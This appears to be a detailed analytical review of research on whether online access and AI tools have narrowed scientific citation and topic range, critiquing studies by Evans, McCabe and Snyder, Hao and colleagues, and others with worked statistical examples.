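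The controls replace the single steady trend that Evans used. Every combination of publication year and citation year has its own time effect, so articles from 1970 and 1990 can follow different trends. The model also fits a separate curve for each journal and each ten-year span of volumes to show how citations change as a volume ages, since citations usually peak in the fifth year and then decline.

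JSTOR tended to add many years of a journal at once, which helps separate the effect of online access on citations from the effect of age. In 1996 it added the 1956 to 1989 volumes of the *American Economic Review*. The 1956 volume was then 40 years old and the 1957 volume was 39. Because the 1956 volume was available only in print when it was 39, its citations at that age give a rough estimate of how often the 1957 volume would have been cited without JSTOR.

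McCabe and Snyder added their controls in stages. Without baselines, the median of their estimates for different periods was almost 300% more citations for online volumes. Earlier studies had found similarly large effects when they compared online articles with print articles that may not have been as good. Adding a baseline for each volume reduced the median to 5%. Adding the age curves as well reduced it to 1%, and no period had a statistically significant effect.

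These results concern how many citations a volume received, while Evans's main results concern how many different articles authors cited and how concentrated the citations were. When McCabe and Snyder imitated the time trend from Evans's 2008 model, they got online effects as high as 61% where their full model found almost none. A trend of that kind can therefore produce a large false effect. But they ran this test on total citations, and the false effects were largest, and positive, for recent articles. The test doesn't show how far the trend distorted Evans's own measures, or in which direction.

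They also do not address his estimator, the negative binomial model whose fixed effects Allison rejects. Their own model avoids that problem by using conventional baselines, but it is a different analysis, not a corrected version of his.

#### What JSTOR changed

The average effect was zero, but the effect differed between archives. When the number of institutions subscribing to JSTOR doubled, citations to the volumes it carried rose by around 10%. Elsevier's archive of back issues had no measurable effect. JSTOR's effect was generally strongest for the oldest articles, at 17% for those from 1956 to 1965 when no other channel carried them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that deeper archives lead authors to cite newer work, at least in economics. The effect may have been weaker for recent articles partly because readers could find them elsewhere. By 2005, authors had posted free preprints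 of more than half of the new economics articles that McCabe and Snyder checked.

The test closest to Evans's claim about narrowing uses the share of a volume's articles cited at least once in a given year, which averaged 21%. A volume has a fixed number of articles, so a higher share means that authors cited more of them. The estimates imply that doubling JSTOR subscriptions raised this share by about 18% of its previous value for articles from 1956 to 1965 and by 5% for those from 1976 to 1985, whereas Evans's models predict a fall. There was no clear effect for the newest articles.

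McCabe and Snyder also divided each volume's articles into five groups by their early citations. JSTOR increased citations to popular and less popular articles alike, although the estimates for the bottom fifth are too noisy for a firm conclusion. Obscure articles may benefit from being easier to find and obtain, and famous ones may also be cited more because researchers in other fields, who would cite only the best-known work, can now access them.

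There are two reasons not to treat this as a full refutation. Evans's directory left out JSTOR, the archive with the clearest effect in economics, so his data largely missed it. He also found less narrowing in business and law than in the life sciences. McCabe and Snyder did repeat part of their work on 100 biology and 100 history journals, with similar results for JSTOR, but that comparison was about total citations.

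Other studies looked at who gains from access. In 2008, Davis and colleagues ran an experiment with journals of the American Physiological Society, making a random selection of articles free on publication and keeping the rest behind a paywall for a year. After one year, the free articles had no more citations than the others. Because the selection was random, differences in quality can't explain the result. The finding weakens the idea that free access strongly redirects citations, though the experiment didn't measure how many different articles authors cite.

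Depken and Ward (2009) found that authors whose institutions had access to more JSTOR journals cited those journals more and other journals less. This offers some support for Evans's worry, since convenient access might draw attention away from work outside the collection. But McCabe and Snyder warn that the method exaggerates both effects, because citations to accessible journals rise automatically when more journals count as accessible.

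### Google's studies of older articles and lesser journals

Seven Google employees wrote two studies in 2014 that suggested researchers were citing more broadly. In both, they credited easier searching. Google had an interest in that explanation because it runs Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work.

Verstak and colleagues examined citations from English-language articles published between 1990 and 2013. The share of citations going to articles at least ten years old rose from about 28% in 1990 to 36% in 2013. It rose in seven of nine broad areas, reaching 46% in business and economics and 28% in computer science, but barely changed in chemistry and engineering. The increase after 2002 was about double the increase before, which they attribute to digitised back issues and to search engines that rank results by relevance instead of date. *Reviving the past* (Martín-Martín, Orduña-Malea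 and colleagues, 2015), a study done outside Google with a different data source, found very similar results.

Singh, Sarkar and colleagues (2015), in *Sic Transit Gloria Manuscriptum*, argued instead that old papers receive a growing share of citations because there are ever more of them to cite. The share going to any fixed set of papers still falls over time. Computer science papers from the 1970s received 70.5% of the field's citations in that decade, then 29.2%, 6.4% and 2.8% in the next three.

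But the number of new papers grows too. If output grows at a constant rate $g$, the share of all existing papers that are at least ten years old is

$$(1+g)^{-10}$$

which stays the same from year to year. At 5% growth it is always about 61%. A larger stock of old papers therefore can't raise their share of citations by itself. Either growth must slow down, or authors must become more willing to cite old work. Singh and colleagues show that individual papers still fade, which is compatible with both.

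None of this directly contradicts Evans's result for his own period, because his data end in 2005 and Google Scholar appeared only in late 2004. Earlier search tools commonly listed the newest articles first, so searching could have made citations newer in the 1990s and older once search tools stopped putting the newest first. A study of library logs cited by Verstak and colleagues fits this account. It found that readers who arrived from search services were far more likely to open older articles than readers who were browsing.

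Citing older papers doesn't necessarily mean citing a broader range of them. In *Back to the past*, Martín-Martín, Orduna-Malea and Ayllón (2016) suggest that Google Scholar contributed to the growth in old citations because its ranking favours highly cited documents and users mostly look at the first page of results. If so, that ranking could make citations both older and more concentrated.

The other Google study, *Rise of the Rest* (Acharya, Verstak and colleagues, 2014), defined the ten most-cited journals in each of 261 subject categories as elite, with a new list each year. Other journals' share of citations rose from 27% in 1995 to 47% in 2013. In the median category, the number of the year's 1,000 most-cited articles published outside the elite journals rose from 149 to 245.

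The fixed number of ten weakens the comparison. If a category had 50 equally cited journals, ten of them would receive 20% of the citations. If it grew to 100, ten would receive 10%, even if authors chose what to cite in the same way. The sample adds to this problem because it includes only journals and conferences that published at least 100 articles between 2009 and 2013, so it takes in recent start-ups but omits journals that had closed before then. *Are elite journals declining?* (2013), by Larivière, Lozano and Gingras, also found that other journals were publishing a growing proportion of the top-cited papers. According to Acharya and colleagues, that decline of the traditional leaders began around 1990, again before journals went online.

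### Inequality among papers and among scientists

More recent work has found that citation concentration is increasing again, or perhaps never stopped increasing. In *The narrowing of literature use and the restricted mobility of papers*, Varga (2022) finds that citations have been concentrating on the top papers since 1970, even though a larger proportion of the literature now receives at least a few citations. A paper's popularity has also become easier to predict from its earlier citations. The growth in the proportion of papers cited agrees with Larivière and colleagues, but the concentration on top papers conflicts with their finding that citations have spread out since 1990, and with the stability that Kim and colleagues found after correcting for growth.

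*Global citation inequality is on the rise* (Nielsen and Andersen, 2021) studied scientists instead of papers. Its sample covered 4 million authors and 26 million articles from 2000 to 2015 (University of Copenhagen, *Research literature increasingly dominated by a few 'elite researchers'*). The most-cited 1% of authors increased their share of citations from 14% to 21% (Times Higher Education, *Elite scientists increase stranglehold on academic publishing*, 2021).

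Citation inequality can rise among scientists without rising among papers. If every paper in a field receives ten citations, a professor who goes from signing two papers a year to four doubles their citations, even though the papers remain equally cited. The rise among scientists coincided with more collaboration and more authors per paper. In Aarhus University's *21 per cent of all citations go to the elite*, one of the researchers named huge teams as a possible cause but said more research was needed to establish the link.

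Sun, Caccioli and Livan (2023), in *Ranking mobility and impact inequality in early academic careers*, found a different trend among scientists of the same career age. They grouped scientists by the year of their first publication and calculated the Gini coefficient of the citations to their first five years of work. Inequality fell steadily from the 1986 group to the 2003 group, then rose through the 2008 group. Sun and colleagues note that the later rise agrees with Nielsen and Andersen but rests on only a few years of data. Their groups also include only scientists who published again in their second five years, about 20% of the total. And inequality can fall among people who started together while it grows across the whole profession, if established scientists pull further ahead of newcomers.

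### Where the dispute stands

Evans and his first critics agree that references have been getting older and that authors cite a larger number of different papers than they used to. Whether citations have become more concentrated at the top of the distribution is still unsettled, because the answer depends on the measure and on the correction for growth. Varga found concentration, as did Nielsen and Andersen, but no study described here links either finding to online journals.

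Evans's causal claim is weakest in economics and business, where the better-controlled study found that the most effective archive increased the share of articles cited. None of these studies tested his result as directly in the life sciences, where he reported the largest narrowing. Such a test could apply McCabe and Snyder's controls to Evans's outcomes, the number of distinct articles cited and the Herfindahl index, using online dates that include JSTOR. It would need to use the decade after 1995, because 88% of the volumes in McCabe and Snyder's sample were online by 2005, leaving few print-only volumes for comparison.

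## What scientists who use AI gain

Evans later returned to the subject with Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and Yong Li of Tsinghua University in Beijing. They released a preprint of their study, *Artificial Intelligence Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), and *Nature* published the final version in January 2026. One of the reviewers was Luis Amaral, who had disputed Evans's findings in 2008.

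"Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus" reports that scientists who use AI publish more, receive more citations and lead projects sooner, while papers that use AI collectively cover a narrower range of topics. If using AI does advance careers, scientists have a reason to keep adopting it even if it narrows their field.

### How the study finds AI papers

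Hao and colleagues took English-language papers from 1980 to 2025 with complete titles and abstracts from OpenAlex. They kept 41,298,433 papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Medicine is the largest discipline, with 24.3 million papers, and geology the smallest, with 2.4 million. Some papers belong to more than one discipline. The team left out computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods, to study how other sciences use them.

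OpenAlex has no field that shows whether a paper used AI. Earlier studies searched for phrases such as "neural network", but someone has to choose the phrases, and the list goes out of date. Hao and colleagues instead trained a classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. One copy of the model processes titles and another processes abstracts. Each estimates the probability that the paper used AI, and the classifier averages the two estimates.

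The team had no large set of hand-labelled papers, so they trained their model in two stages. They first used 26,165 papers from eight well-known AI journals and conferences as examples of AI papers, and a random 1% of the remaining papers as examples of other work. They then used the model to score every journal and conference in OpenAlex. They made a longer list of AI venues from those with more than 100 papers and an average probability above 80%, and added any with "machine learning" or "artificial intelligence" in their names. They took 31,311 examples from that list for a second round of training.

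The finished classifier labelled 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total, as AI papers. To test it, twelve researchers with experience in AI labelled 1,320 papers without seeing its answers. Three of them judged each paper, and they almost always agreed. Against their majority verdict, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.875. This score combines precision $P$, the share of labelled papers that really use AI, with recall $R$, the share of papers using AI that the classifier finds:

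$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If the two rates were equal, the classifier would find 87.5% of the AI papers, and 12.5% of its labels would be wrong.

Those rates probably don't hold across all 41 million papers. If 0.75% of papers use AI, a random sample of 1,320 would contain about ten of them. But Hao and colleagues report F1 scores of at least 0.78 in all 36 subgroups of the sample, which is possible only if every subgroup included AI papers. The sample must therefore have contained far more AI papers than a random one would, so it is a poor basis for estimating how many the classifier misses. If one in 200 of the papers labelled as non-AI did use AI, the classifier missed about 205,000 papers, two-thirds as many as it found. The team acknowledges that the method misses AI use that authors don't mention.

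The study's definition of AI is broad. In chemistry, the most common method in AI papers from 1991 to 2005 was principal component analysis, a statistical technique more than a century old that condenses many related measurements into a few. The most common methods overall include support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and convolutional neural networks, which recognise patterns in images. LLMs had become the third most common method by 2025.

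An AI user in this study is therefore usually someone who has applied machine learning to data. A chemist who asks ChatGPT to polish an abstract doesn't count unless the title or abstract gives some sign of it. Hao and colleagues repeated the citation analysis on the 4.8 million papers published since 2023 and found the same pattern, but those papers have had little time to be cited.

### More papers and more citations

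On average, scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who don't and receive 4.84 times as many citations. Most of the lead in citations comes from publishing more papers, but AI users also receive about 60% more citations per paper (4.84 / 3.02 ≈ 1.6). In physics, users receive 183 citations a year and non-users 51, according to Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026).

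AI papers receive 98.7% more citations a year than other papers. To see whether any fashionable technology has the same advantage, Hao and colleagues looked at papers with "nano" in the title. Nanotechnology papers also had a lead at first, but it eventually disappeared, while the lead of AI papers lasted for decades after publication. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) also reports a citation advantage for AI papers, which is slightly larger after ten years than after three.

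*Translating AI into scientific impact* (2026) measures papers' engagement with AI by their references instead of their methods. Papers with at least one AI-related reference received more citations over five years than papers with none. The estimates imply that this advantage grows until AI work makes up about 55% of a paper's references, and then shrinks.

These comparisons don't show that using AI in a given project would bring it more citations. AI papers may be on subjects that attract more citations anyway, such as medical imaging, where many groups work on similar problems and cite each other.

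### Smaller teams and earlier leadership

AI papers have 5.57 authors on average, compared with 6.90 for other papers. Junior scientists account for about two-thirds of the difference, averaging 1.99 on AI papers and 2.89 on others. Hao and colleagues count a scientist as junior until they first appear as last author, the position that usually goes to the project's leader in these fields. They describe the difference as a reduction in team size, but they compared different projects and didn't follow the same teams over time. Analysing existing data may take fewer people than running a laboratory experiment, whether or not anyone uses AI.

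The team then followed 2,282,029 scientists who began as juniors. Those who used AI were 13.64% more likely than the others to become project leaders, and 45% of them did. The evidence for this difference is weak, because the team reports only that the p-value was below 0.2 in four of the six disciplines, and the usual threshold is 0.05.

Their best-known career result is that AI users who become leaders do so 1.37 years earlier. It comes from a birth–death model, which describes how members enter and leave a population. Here a "birth" is a scientist's first publication and a "death" is the end of their time as a junior. In its final form, the model assumes that the chance of becoming a leader is the same every year, however long someone has waited. The share of future leaders who are still juniors after $t$ years is then

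$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

The fitted rate $\lambda$ at which junior scientists become leaders is 0.130 for those who don't use AI and 0.158 for those who do. Each year, about 12% of the remaining juniors who don't use AI become leaders, compared with about 15% of those who do.

Hao and colleagues calculate the average for waits of more than one year. Because the yearly chance never changes, someone who has already waited a year can expect to wait another $1/\lambda$ years:

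$$E[t \mid t > 1] = \frac{1}{\lambda} + 1$$

This gives 7.33 years for users and about 8.70 for non-users, a difference of 1.37.

The curves' close fit to the data doesn't show that AI shortened the wait. To work with complete careers, the team left out everyone still publishing after 2022. AI was much rarer in earlier decades, so the users in the sample probably started more recently on average. A scientist who first published in 2014 could be in the sample only if they had become a leader and stopped publishing by the end of 2022, so they waited at most eight years, while someone who started in 1985 could have waited decades. Users would then have shorter average waits even if AI had no effect, and the model doesn't adjust for the year a career began.

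It is also unclear whether scientists used AI before they became leaders. The team classified them by whether they had published an AI paper, and the stated rule doesn't require that paper to come first. A scientist who first led a project in year six and first published a machine learning paper in year ten would count as a junior who used AI.

The estimates also changed between versions of the study. In the 2024 preprint, Hao and colleagues reported that AI users published 67% more papers a year than non-users and became leaders about four years earlier. In the final version, they published 202% more and became leaders 1.37 years earlier. The preprint used 67.9 million papers, and one difference is that the final version kept only those in English. AI users were ahead in both versions, but the size of their lead evidently depends a great deal on how the team assembled the data.

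### Who counts as an AI user

The rule that one AI paper makes someone an AI user also affects the comparison of output, because prolific authors have more chances to publish one. If each paper has a probability $p$ of getting the AI label, the probability that an author of $n$ papers has at least one labelled paper is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

*Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* applies the same formula to the number of papers an author posts in a month. If 0.75% of papers received the label at random, an author of 3 papers would have a 2% chance of being counted as an "AI user", and an author of 30 papers would have a 20% chance.

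This can produce a large gap by itself. Imagine 10,000 scientists with careers of equal length, of whom 1,000 write 30 papers each and 9,000 write 3 each:

| | All scientists | At least one labelled paper | No labelled papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of 30 papers | 1,000 | 202 | 798 |
| Authors of 3 papers | 9,000 | 201 | 8,799 |
| Average papers per author | 5.7 | 16.5 | 5.2 |

The "AI users" publish 3.15 times as many papers as the rest, even though the label is meaningless. This ratio is close to the reported 3.02 only by coincidence, since a different mix of authors would give a different ratio. The false gap is larger when output is more unequal, and scientists differ greatly in how much they publish. Real AI papers are not a random selection, so some of the actual gap may have other causes. But a ratio of 3 isn't by itself evidence that AI makes scientists more productive.

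If the label creates part of the gap, leaving out people who publish only occasionally should reduce it. Hao and colleagues repeated the comparison among 1.5 million scientists who had published in at least five consecutive years. AI users in this group had 2.40 times as many papers and 3.88 times as many citations as the others. Among those with at least ten consecutive years, the ratios were 2.41 and 4.31. All four ratios are lower than in the full sample. They are still large, but some regular authors publish far more than others.

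### Scientists with similar beginnings

Scientists who were already on their way to success might be more likely to take up AI, so Hao and colleagues compared 11,019 scientists who began using AI in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who had similar records in their first three years but never used it. By the tenth year, the adopters received 24.45% more citations a year. Among scientists who had published similar numbers of papers early on, the adopters published 9.61% more papers a year by the tenth year. The pattern was the same for 9,837 scientists who began using AI in their fifth year.

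| | All AI users compared with non-users | Matched adopters, tenth career year |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | 202% more | 9.61% more |
| Citations per year | 384% more | 24.45% more |

The two columns cover different people at different stages, so selection may not explain the whole drop. But the matched figures are a much better guide to how AI might help a scientist's career, and journalists have mostly repeated the larger figures.

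Even the matched figures may be too high, because scientists with the same early citations can still differ in field, university or decade. A doctoral student who joins a well-funded medical imaging group in year three will probably start using AI, but will also gain data, computing power and experienced co-authors, any of which could raise their later output. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* that their own work has the same limit, because who adopts LLMs, and when, is not random.

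The comparison group is oddly small, given how many scientists never use AI. It also included only scientists who never took up AI, so their work after year three affected whether they belonged to it. Scientists who later published a lot had more chances to publish an AI paper and be excluded, while adopters had already qualified in year three, regardless of what they published later.

The invented scientists in the earlier table show how large this bias could be. Suppose adopters and non-adopters had the same prospects in year three and went on to write the numbers of papers in the table. The adopters would average 5.7 later papers, like the population as a whole. The comparison group would average 5.2, because it would include only scientists who never received the label. The adopters would therefore be about 9% ahead with no help from AI, which is close to the 9.61% that Hao and colleagues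 found. The real bias could be larger or smaller, but it favours the adopters. The team could avoid it by comparing adopters with everyone who had not adopted AI by year three, including those who adopted it later, although this could hide part of any real effect.

Scientists who adopt AI do somewhat better than non-adopters with similar early records, but Hao and colleagues can't determine from this matched comparison how much of the difference is due to AI. They argue from it that "AI itself contributes to the observed advantages", but later in the paper they write that they "cannot fully identify the causal linkage" between adopting AI and scientific impact. Their evidence supports the second statement better.

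### Before and after the first AI paper

Another approach is to compare scientists' work with their own earlier work. *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* (Gao and Wang, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) includes this comparison as part of an analysis of 74.6 million publications from 1960 to 2019. Gao and Wang identified the use of AI from phrases such as "deep learning" in titles and abstracts. They counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year, so that fields with many citations don't distort the comparison.

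In most disciplines, papers that mentioned AI were more likely to be hits, and the advantage tended to be larger where AI was less common. When scientists began to work with AI, the share of their papers that became hits tended to rise immediately, which lasting differences in talent can't explain. The rise was smaller for women and for scientists from underrepresented minorities.

But a first AI project can also bring new collaborators. About a third of AI publications outside computer science paired computer scientists with experts in the field. A biologist's papers may therefore do better because of a new colleague's skills or contacts. Gao and Wang describe their analyses as correlational.

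## The range of topics in AI papers

Even if AI helps individual scientists, science as a whole could end up covering a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues found that a sample of AI papers typically covers 4.63% less of the embedding space than an equally large sample of other papers. The data support this finding fairly well, although wording that AI papers share may account for part of the gap. In their abstract, they go further and claim that adopting AI shrinks the range of topics scientists study by 4.63%. The data don't support that claim, because a narrower group of papers reduces the range of topics in science only if it replaces other work.

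### Knowledge extent

Hao and colleagues used a model called SPECTER 2.0 to calculate each paper's embedding from its title and abstract. For a sample of $n$ papers at positions $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the centre is the average position:

$$c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

Knowledge extent is the distance from the centre to the farthest paper:

$$KE = \max_{1 \le i \le n} \|p_i - c\|$$

Other papers outnumber AI papers by about 130 to 1, and a larger group is more likely to include an unusual paper. To make the comparison fair, the team drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random from each discipline and calculated the extent of both samples. They repeated this 1,000 times and compared the medians.

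AI papers covered a narrower range of topics than non-AI papers in all six disciplines. When the team divided the disciplines into more than 200 subfields, they found the same gap in over 70% of them. By chance alone, AI papers would have the narrower range in about half of the subfields, so the tendency is clear, but there are many exceptions.

The extents range from about 11 to 14 units, so a gap of 4.63% is roughly the difference between 13.0 and 12.4. These units measure distance rather than the number of topics, so the gap doesn't imply that AI papers leave out 4.63% of the subjects in a discipline.

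The measure also depends heavily on a single paper. In this example, each sample has ten papers, placed on a line instead of in 768 dimensions:

| Sample | Positions | Centre | Knowledge extent | Average distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | five papers at 0, five at 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | nine papers at 0, one at 10 | 1 | 9 | 1.8 |
| B without its last paper | nine papers at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

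Sample A is evenly divided between two subjects, while nine of the ten papers in sample B share a single subject. Yet B has almost twice the knowledge extent of A, entirely because of one outlying paper.

Repeating the draw 1,000 times makes the result more stable, but it doesn't remove this dependence. If a share $q$ of a group's papers are outliers, the chance that a sample of 1,000 contains at least one is

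$$1 - (1 - q)^{1000}$$

A random sample of 1,000 papers has a 63% chance of containing an outlier if one paper in 1,000 is an outlier, and a 39% chance if one in 2,000 is. Suppose that samples with an outlier have an extent of 13 and samples without one have an extent of 12. The median extent would then be 13 for the group with more outliers and 12 for the other. That is a gap of nearly 8%, although the share of outliers differs by only one paper in 2,000. Real distances vary more smoothly, so the effect would usually be smaller, but a gap of 4.63% could still come from a small number of unusual papers.

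Some of these papers may not be research. OpenAlex contains editorials, letters and corrections, which probably rarely mention an AI method and could lie far from the centre of their discipline. Hao and colleagues removed such items, along with reviews, to check their citation results, but they don't describe doing the same for knowledge extent.

The team also calculated the entropy of each sample, which depends on how all the papers are distributed and not just on the farthest one. AI papers had lower entropy in every discipline, so they are more concentrated in particular areas, and outliers are unlikely to explain the whole result. However, the team gives no formula for this entropy, and its value depends on how one divides the space into areas.

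The gap in knowledge extent also remained when the team measured distance by angle, when they reduced the 768 dimensions to the 135 that carry 90% of the variation, and when they kept only the 23.6 million papers that also appear in Web of Science. It remained among papers published since 2023 as well. This check matters because AI papers are much newer than the others on average. A sample spread over 45 years might cover more subjects simply because science changed during that time, but this can't explain a gap among papers from the same two or three years.

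### Papers that cite the same work

Individual AI papers don't seem to lead to a narrower set of later papers, which would have helped to explain the clustering. Hao and colleagues measured the distance from an original paper to the farthest of the papers that cite it, and found that this distance was 3.46% greater on average for AI papers. One possible reason is that scientists in quite different areas cite the same AI paper because they use its method.

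The team then measured how often the papers in a family cite each other, which they call follow-on engagement. If $n$ papers cite the same original, there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs among them, and in each pair the later paper could cite the earlier one. If $k$ of these citations actually exist, follow-on engagement is

$$EG = \frac{k}{n(n-1)/2} = \frac{2k}{n(n-1)}$$

This share was 22% lower for AI papers than for other papers. Hao and colleagues describe the result as a star, with many papers linked to a central paper and few linked to each other. They contrast this with emerging fields, where authors typically respond to each other's work.

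But the formula gives lower values to papers with more citations, even if each citing paper cites the same number of the others on average. If 11 papers cite an original and each also cites one of the others on average, there are 11 citations among 55 pairs, so engagement is 20%. With 21 citing papers, there are 21 citations among 210 pairs, and engagement is only 10%. AI papers receive almost twice as many citations a year as other papers, so this may explain at least part of the 22%. Comparing AI papers with other papers that have the same number of citations would show whether it does, but Hao and colleagues don't describe such a comparison.

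Low engagement can also have a harmless cause, since a paper that presents a clear method may give its users less to argue about. The team took the measure from earlier research, which found more engagement among the papers citing a work when that work was ambiguous.

Citations to AI papers are also more unequal. Their Gini coefficient is 0.754, compared with 0.690 for other papers, and the top 22% of AI papers receive 80% of the citations. The papers' ages could contribute to this, because a group with many recent papers and a few old ones will have unequal citation counts even if all the papers are equally good. Age is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the team found the same pattern among papers published since 2023. The Gini coefficient measures attention, unlike knowledge extent, and it shows that authors who cite AI papers concentrate on fewer of them.

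Hao and colleagues also suspect that scientists who don't cite each other end up duplicating work. They sampled 590 million pairs of papers that cite the same original paper. In about 9% of the pairs, one paper also cites the other. The median distance between papers was 18% larger in the remaining pairs, but the closest of those pairs were 77% closer together than the closest pairs linked by a citation. The team concludes that some scientists, whom it calls "lonely crowds", do nearly the same work without knowing of each other.

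However, there are more than ten times as many pairs without a citation as with one, and the smallest distance tends to be smaller in a larger group. Two records of the same paper would also be almost identical and wouldn't cite each other. The comparison also doesn't show that AI leads to more duplication, because it is between pairs with and without a citation, not between AI papers and other papers.

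### Topics with plenty of data

Hao and colleagues think AI papers cluster because AI needs data. Their hypothesis, as Celina Zhao describes it in the news article *AI has supercharged scientists—but may have shrunk science* (2026), is that a popular problem leads people to build a large data set, which makes AI useful, and the resulting progress attracts more scientists to the same problem. In an interview for *Using AI gives researchers a career boost* (Brown, 2026), Evans said that AI is good at finding "needles from haystacks", so it draws its users to fields that already have large, structured data sets.

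To test the role of data, the team used the topic labels in OpenAlex, which sort papers into 1,883 topics. They counted how often words such as "data" and "dataset" appear in the titles and abstracts of each topic's papers, and compared this with the topic's share of AI papers. The correlation was positive in all three eras and grew over time:

| Era | Correlation between data words and AI use | Variation in AI use associated with data words |
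|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, 1980–2014 | 0.24 | 6% |
| Deep learning, 2015–2022 | 0.36 | 13% |
| Generative AI, 2023 onward | 0.43 | 18% |

The last column is the square of the correlation. Even in the latest era, this measure of data accounts for less than a fifth of the variation between topics.

AI papers may themselves produce part of the correlation. The team counted data words in the papers of each topic and doesn't mention leaving out AI papers, which presumably use such words more than most. Suppose that in every topic, 20% of other papers and 80% of AI papers contain a data word. The data are then equally abundant everywhere, but the measure still rises with the share of AI papers:

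| Share of AI papers in the topic | Share of all papers with a data word |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 5% | 23% |
| 20% | 32% |

This effect must have been small in the first era, when AI papers were very rare. It would have grown as AI spread, which is also when the correlation rose from 0.24 to 0.43. The team could have counted data words only in papers that didn't use AI. They took that precaution when they tested whether researchers apply AI to topics that already had more influence, and measured influence from those papers alone.

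That test showed almost no relationship. The correlation between a topic's share of AI papers and the average citations of its other papers was below 0.1 in every era. The same was true of funding, measured from 31 million acknowledgements of 32,437 funding agencies. Researchers therefore don't seem to use AI mainly on topics that were already highly cited or well funded. This is some evidence against a feedback loop that starts with popular problems, unless citations and funding are bad measures of popularity.

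The team also asked whether AI papers might cluster only because some topics suit AI better. They rejected this explanation because AI papers receive more citations from non-AI papers than from other AI papers, which suggests that AI research isn't isolated. But more than 99% of the papers in the study are not AI papers, so if the comparison uses raw citation counts, almost any group that small would receive more citations from outside the group than from within it.

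Finally, the team divided topics into ten tiers by each of these factors and compared AI papers with other papers in the same tier. AI papers had a smaller knowledge extent in every tier, including among topics with similar amounts of data. So either data words are a poor measure of available data, or something else also brings AI papers closer together.

### Would any shared method cluster?

One possible explanation for the smaller knowledge extent of AI papers is that they describe similar methods. Hao and colleagues used titles and abstracts both to identify AI papers and to measure how far apart the papers are. A paper on skin cancer and a paper on satellite images may both mention convolutional neural networks, image classification and accuracy on a test set. They would probably lie closer together than two papers on the same subjects that use a microscope and a field survey. This similarity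 in wording can reduce knowledge extent even if AI users study as many subjects as everyone else.

Papers that use any one method probably cover fewer topics than papers in general. Scientists use brain scanners to study brains, for example, and carbon dating to study old organic material. The non-AI papers in the study used every method in natural science, as well as theory and argument, so one would expect them to cover more topics than papers that share a method. A fairer test would compare AI papers with papers that use another widespread technique, such as mass spectrometry. Hao and colleagues compared AI with nanotechnology in their analysis of citations, but don't report the same comparison for knowledge extent.

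*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) comes closest to such a test. It covers 227 million works in OpenAlex from 1960 to 2024, across 46 fields, including the social sciences and humanities. An LLM extracted the sentences about methods from each abstract, listed the methods and classified each as AI or not. Unlike a search for AI terms, this separates papers that use AI from those that only discuss it. Five people checked 911 abstracts, and the model's F1 score for recognising AI methods was about 0.9.

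Castro-Torres and colleagues compared three groups of works published since the early 2000s in each field: works that use AI methods, works that use other methods, and works that report no method. They calculated the share of each group that belongs to its five most common topics. In most fields, this share was about 20 percentage points higher for AI works than for the other two groups. There was no apparent difference between the other two groups. AI works were also less evenly distributed over topics, as measured by Shannon entropy.

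This is useful support for Hao and colleagues because it doesn't rely on distances in embedding space, and a measure based on five topics is much less sensitive to a single odd paper. The gap was smaller in a few fields, such as education and computer science, but always in the same direction.

Works that use other methods are a weak control for judging whether AI is unusual. As a group, they are no more concentrated than works without any of these methods, but a pooled group can look diverse even if every method in it clusters more than AI does. Suppose there are ten techniques, each with the same number of papers and each confined to its own five topics. The top five topics would contain all the papers for any one technique, but only 10% of the papers when the ten are pooled, because the pooled papers cover 50 topics.

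AI is also a pooled group, although a smaller one. It includes techniques as different as support vector machines and LLMs, so the clustering of its papers is more striking than it would be for a single instrument. The next step would be to split the other methods into groups of similar size and calculate the top-five share for each.

Another difficulty is that some topic labels refer to methods. Hao and colleagues found that labels such as "Artificial Intelligence" and "Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition" are among the most common for AI papers. If OpenAlex gives two AI papers the same label because of their method, they count as the same topic even if one is about tumours and the other about galaxies. Castro-Torres and colleagues also did not adjust the top-five shares for year, language and type of publication, as they did their other results, although AI works are newer than the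 rest.

Both studies also rely on abstracts, which often don't mention AI. In about 348,000 articles from the journal *PLOS ONE*, Castro-Torres and colleagues found AI methods in 2.1% of abstracts but 7.6% of full texts, though they caution that the full-text search may include more false positives. Authors are probably more likely to mention AI in the abstract when it is central to the paper. If scientists who use AI as a minor tool work on a wider range of subjects, both studies exaggerate how much AI users cluster.

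#### Ties to computer science

*When AI Meets Science* also reports that almost 75% of AI works cite at least one work from computer science, compared with less than 30% of other works. AI works are about as likely as other works to cite the remaining outside fields. Between a third and a half of AI works also report a linear model, a family of standard statistical methods, compared with about a quarter of works that use other methods. Castro-Torres and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has not yet transformed research methods. It may also mean that many authors report a standard model to compare with a new one.

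The shared references could affect Hao and colleagues' results, because SPECTER 2.0 was trained partly on citations. If AI papers in medicine and geology both draw on computer science, the model may place them closer to that field and therefore to one another.

Duede, Dolan and colleagues (2024), in *Oil & Water?*, had already found a shift of this kind using the same embedding model. They searched the abstracts of about 77 million papers from 1985 to 2022 for AI terms. They first checked whether AI papers were confined to a few journals. For each of 20 fields, they subtracted the Gini coefficient of AI papers' shares across journals from 1, so a higher value means AI is more widespread. The value rose quickly in every field during the last decade.

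For each field and year, they then calculated the centre of the AI papers and the centre of the other papers. As AI spread through a field's journals, the centre of its AI papers tended to move towards AI research in computer science and away from the field's other papers. Duede and colleagues compare the two groups of papers to oil and water.

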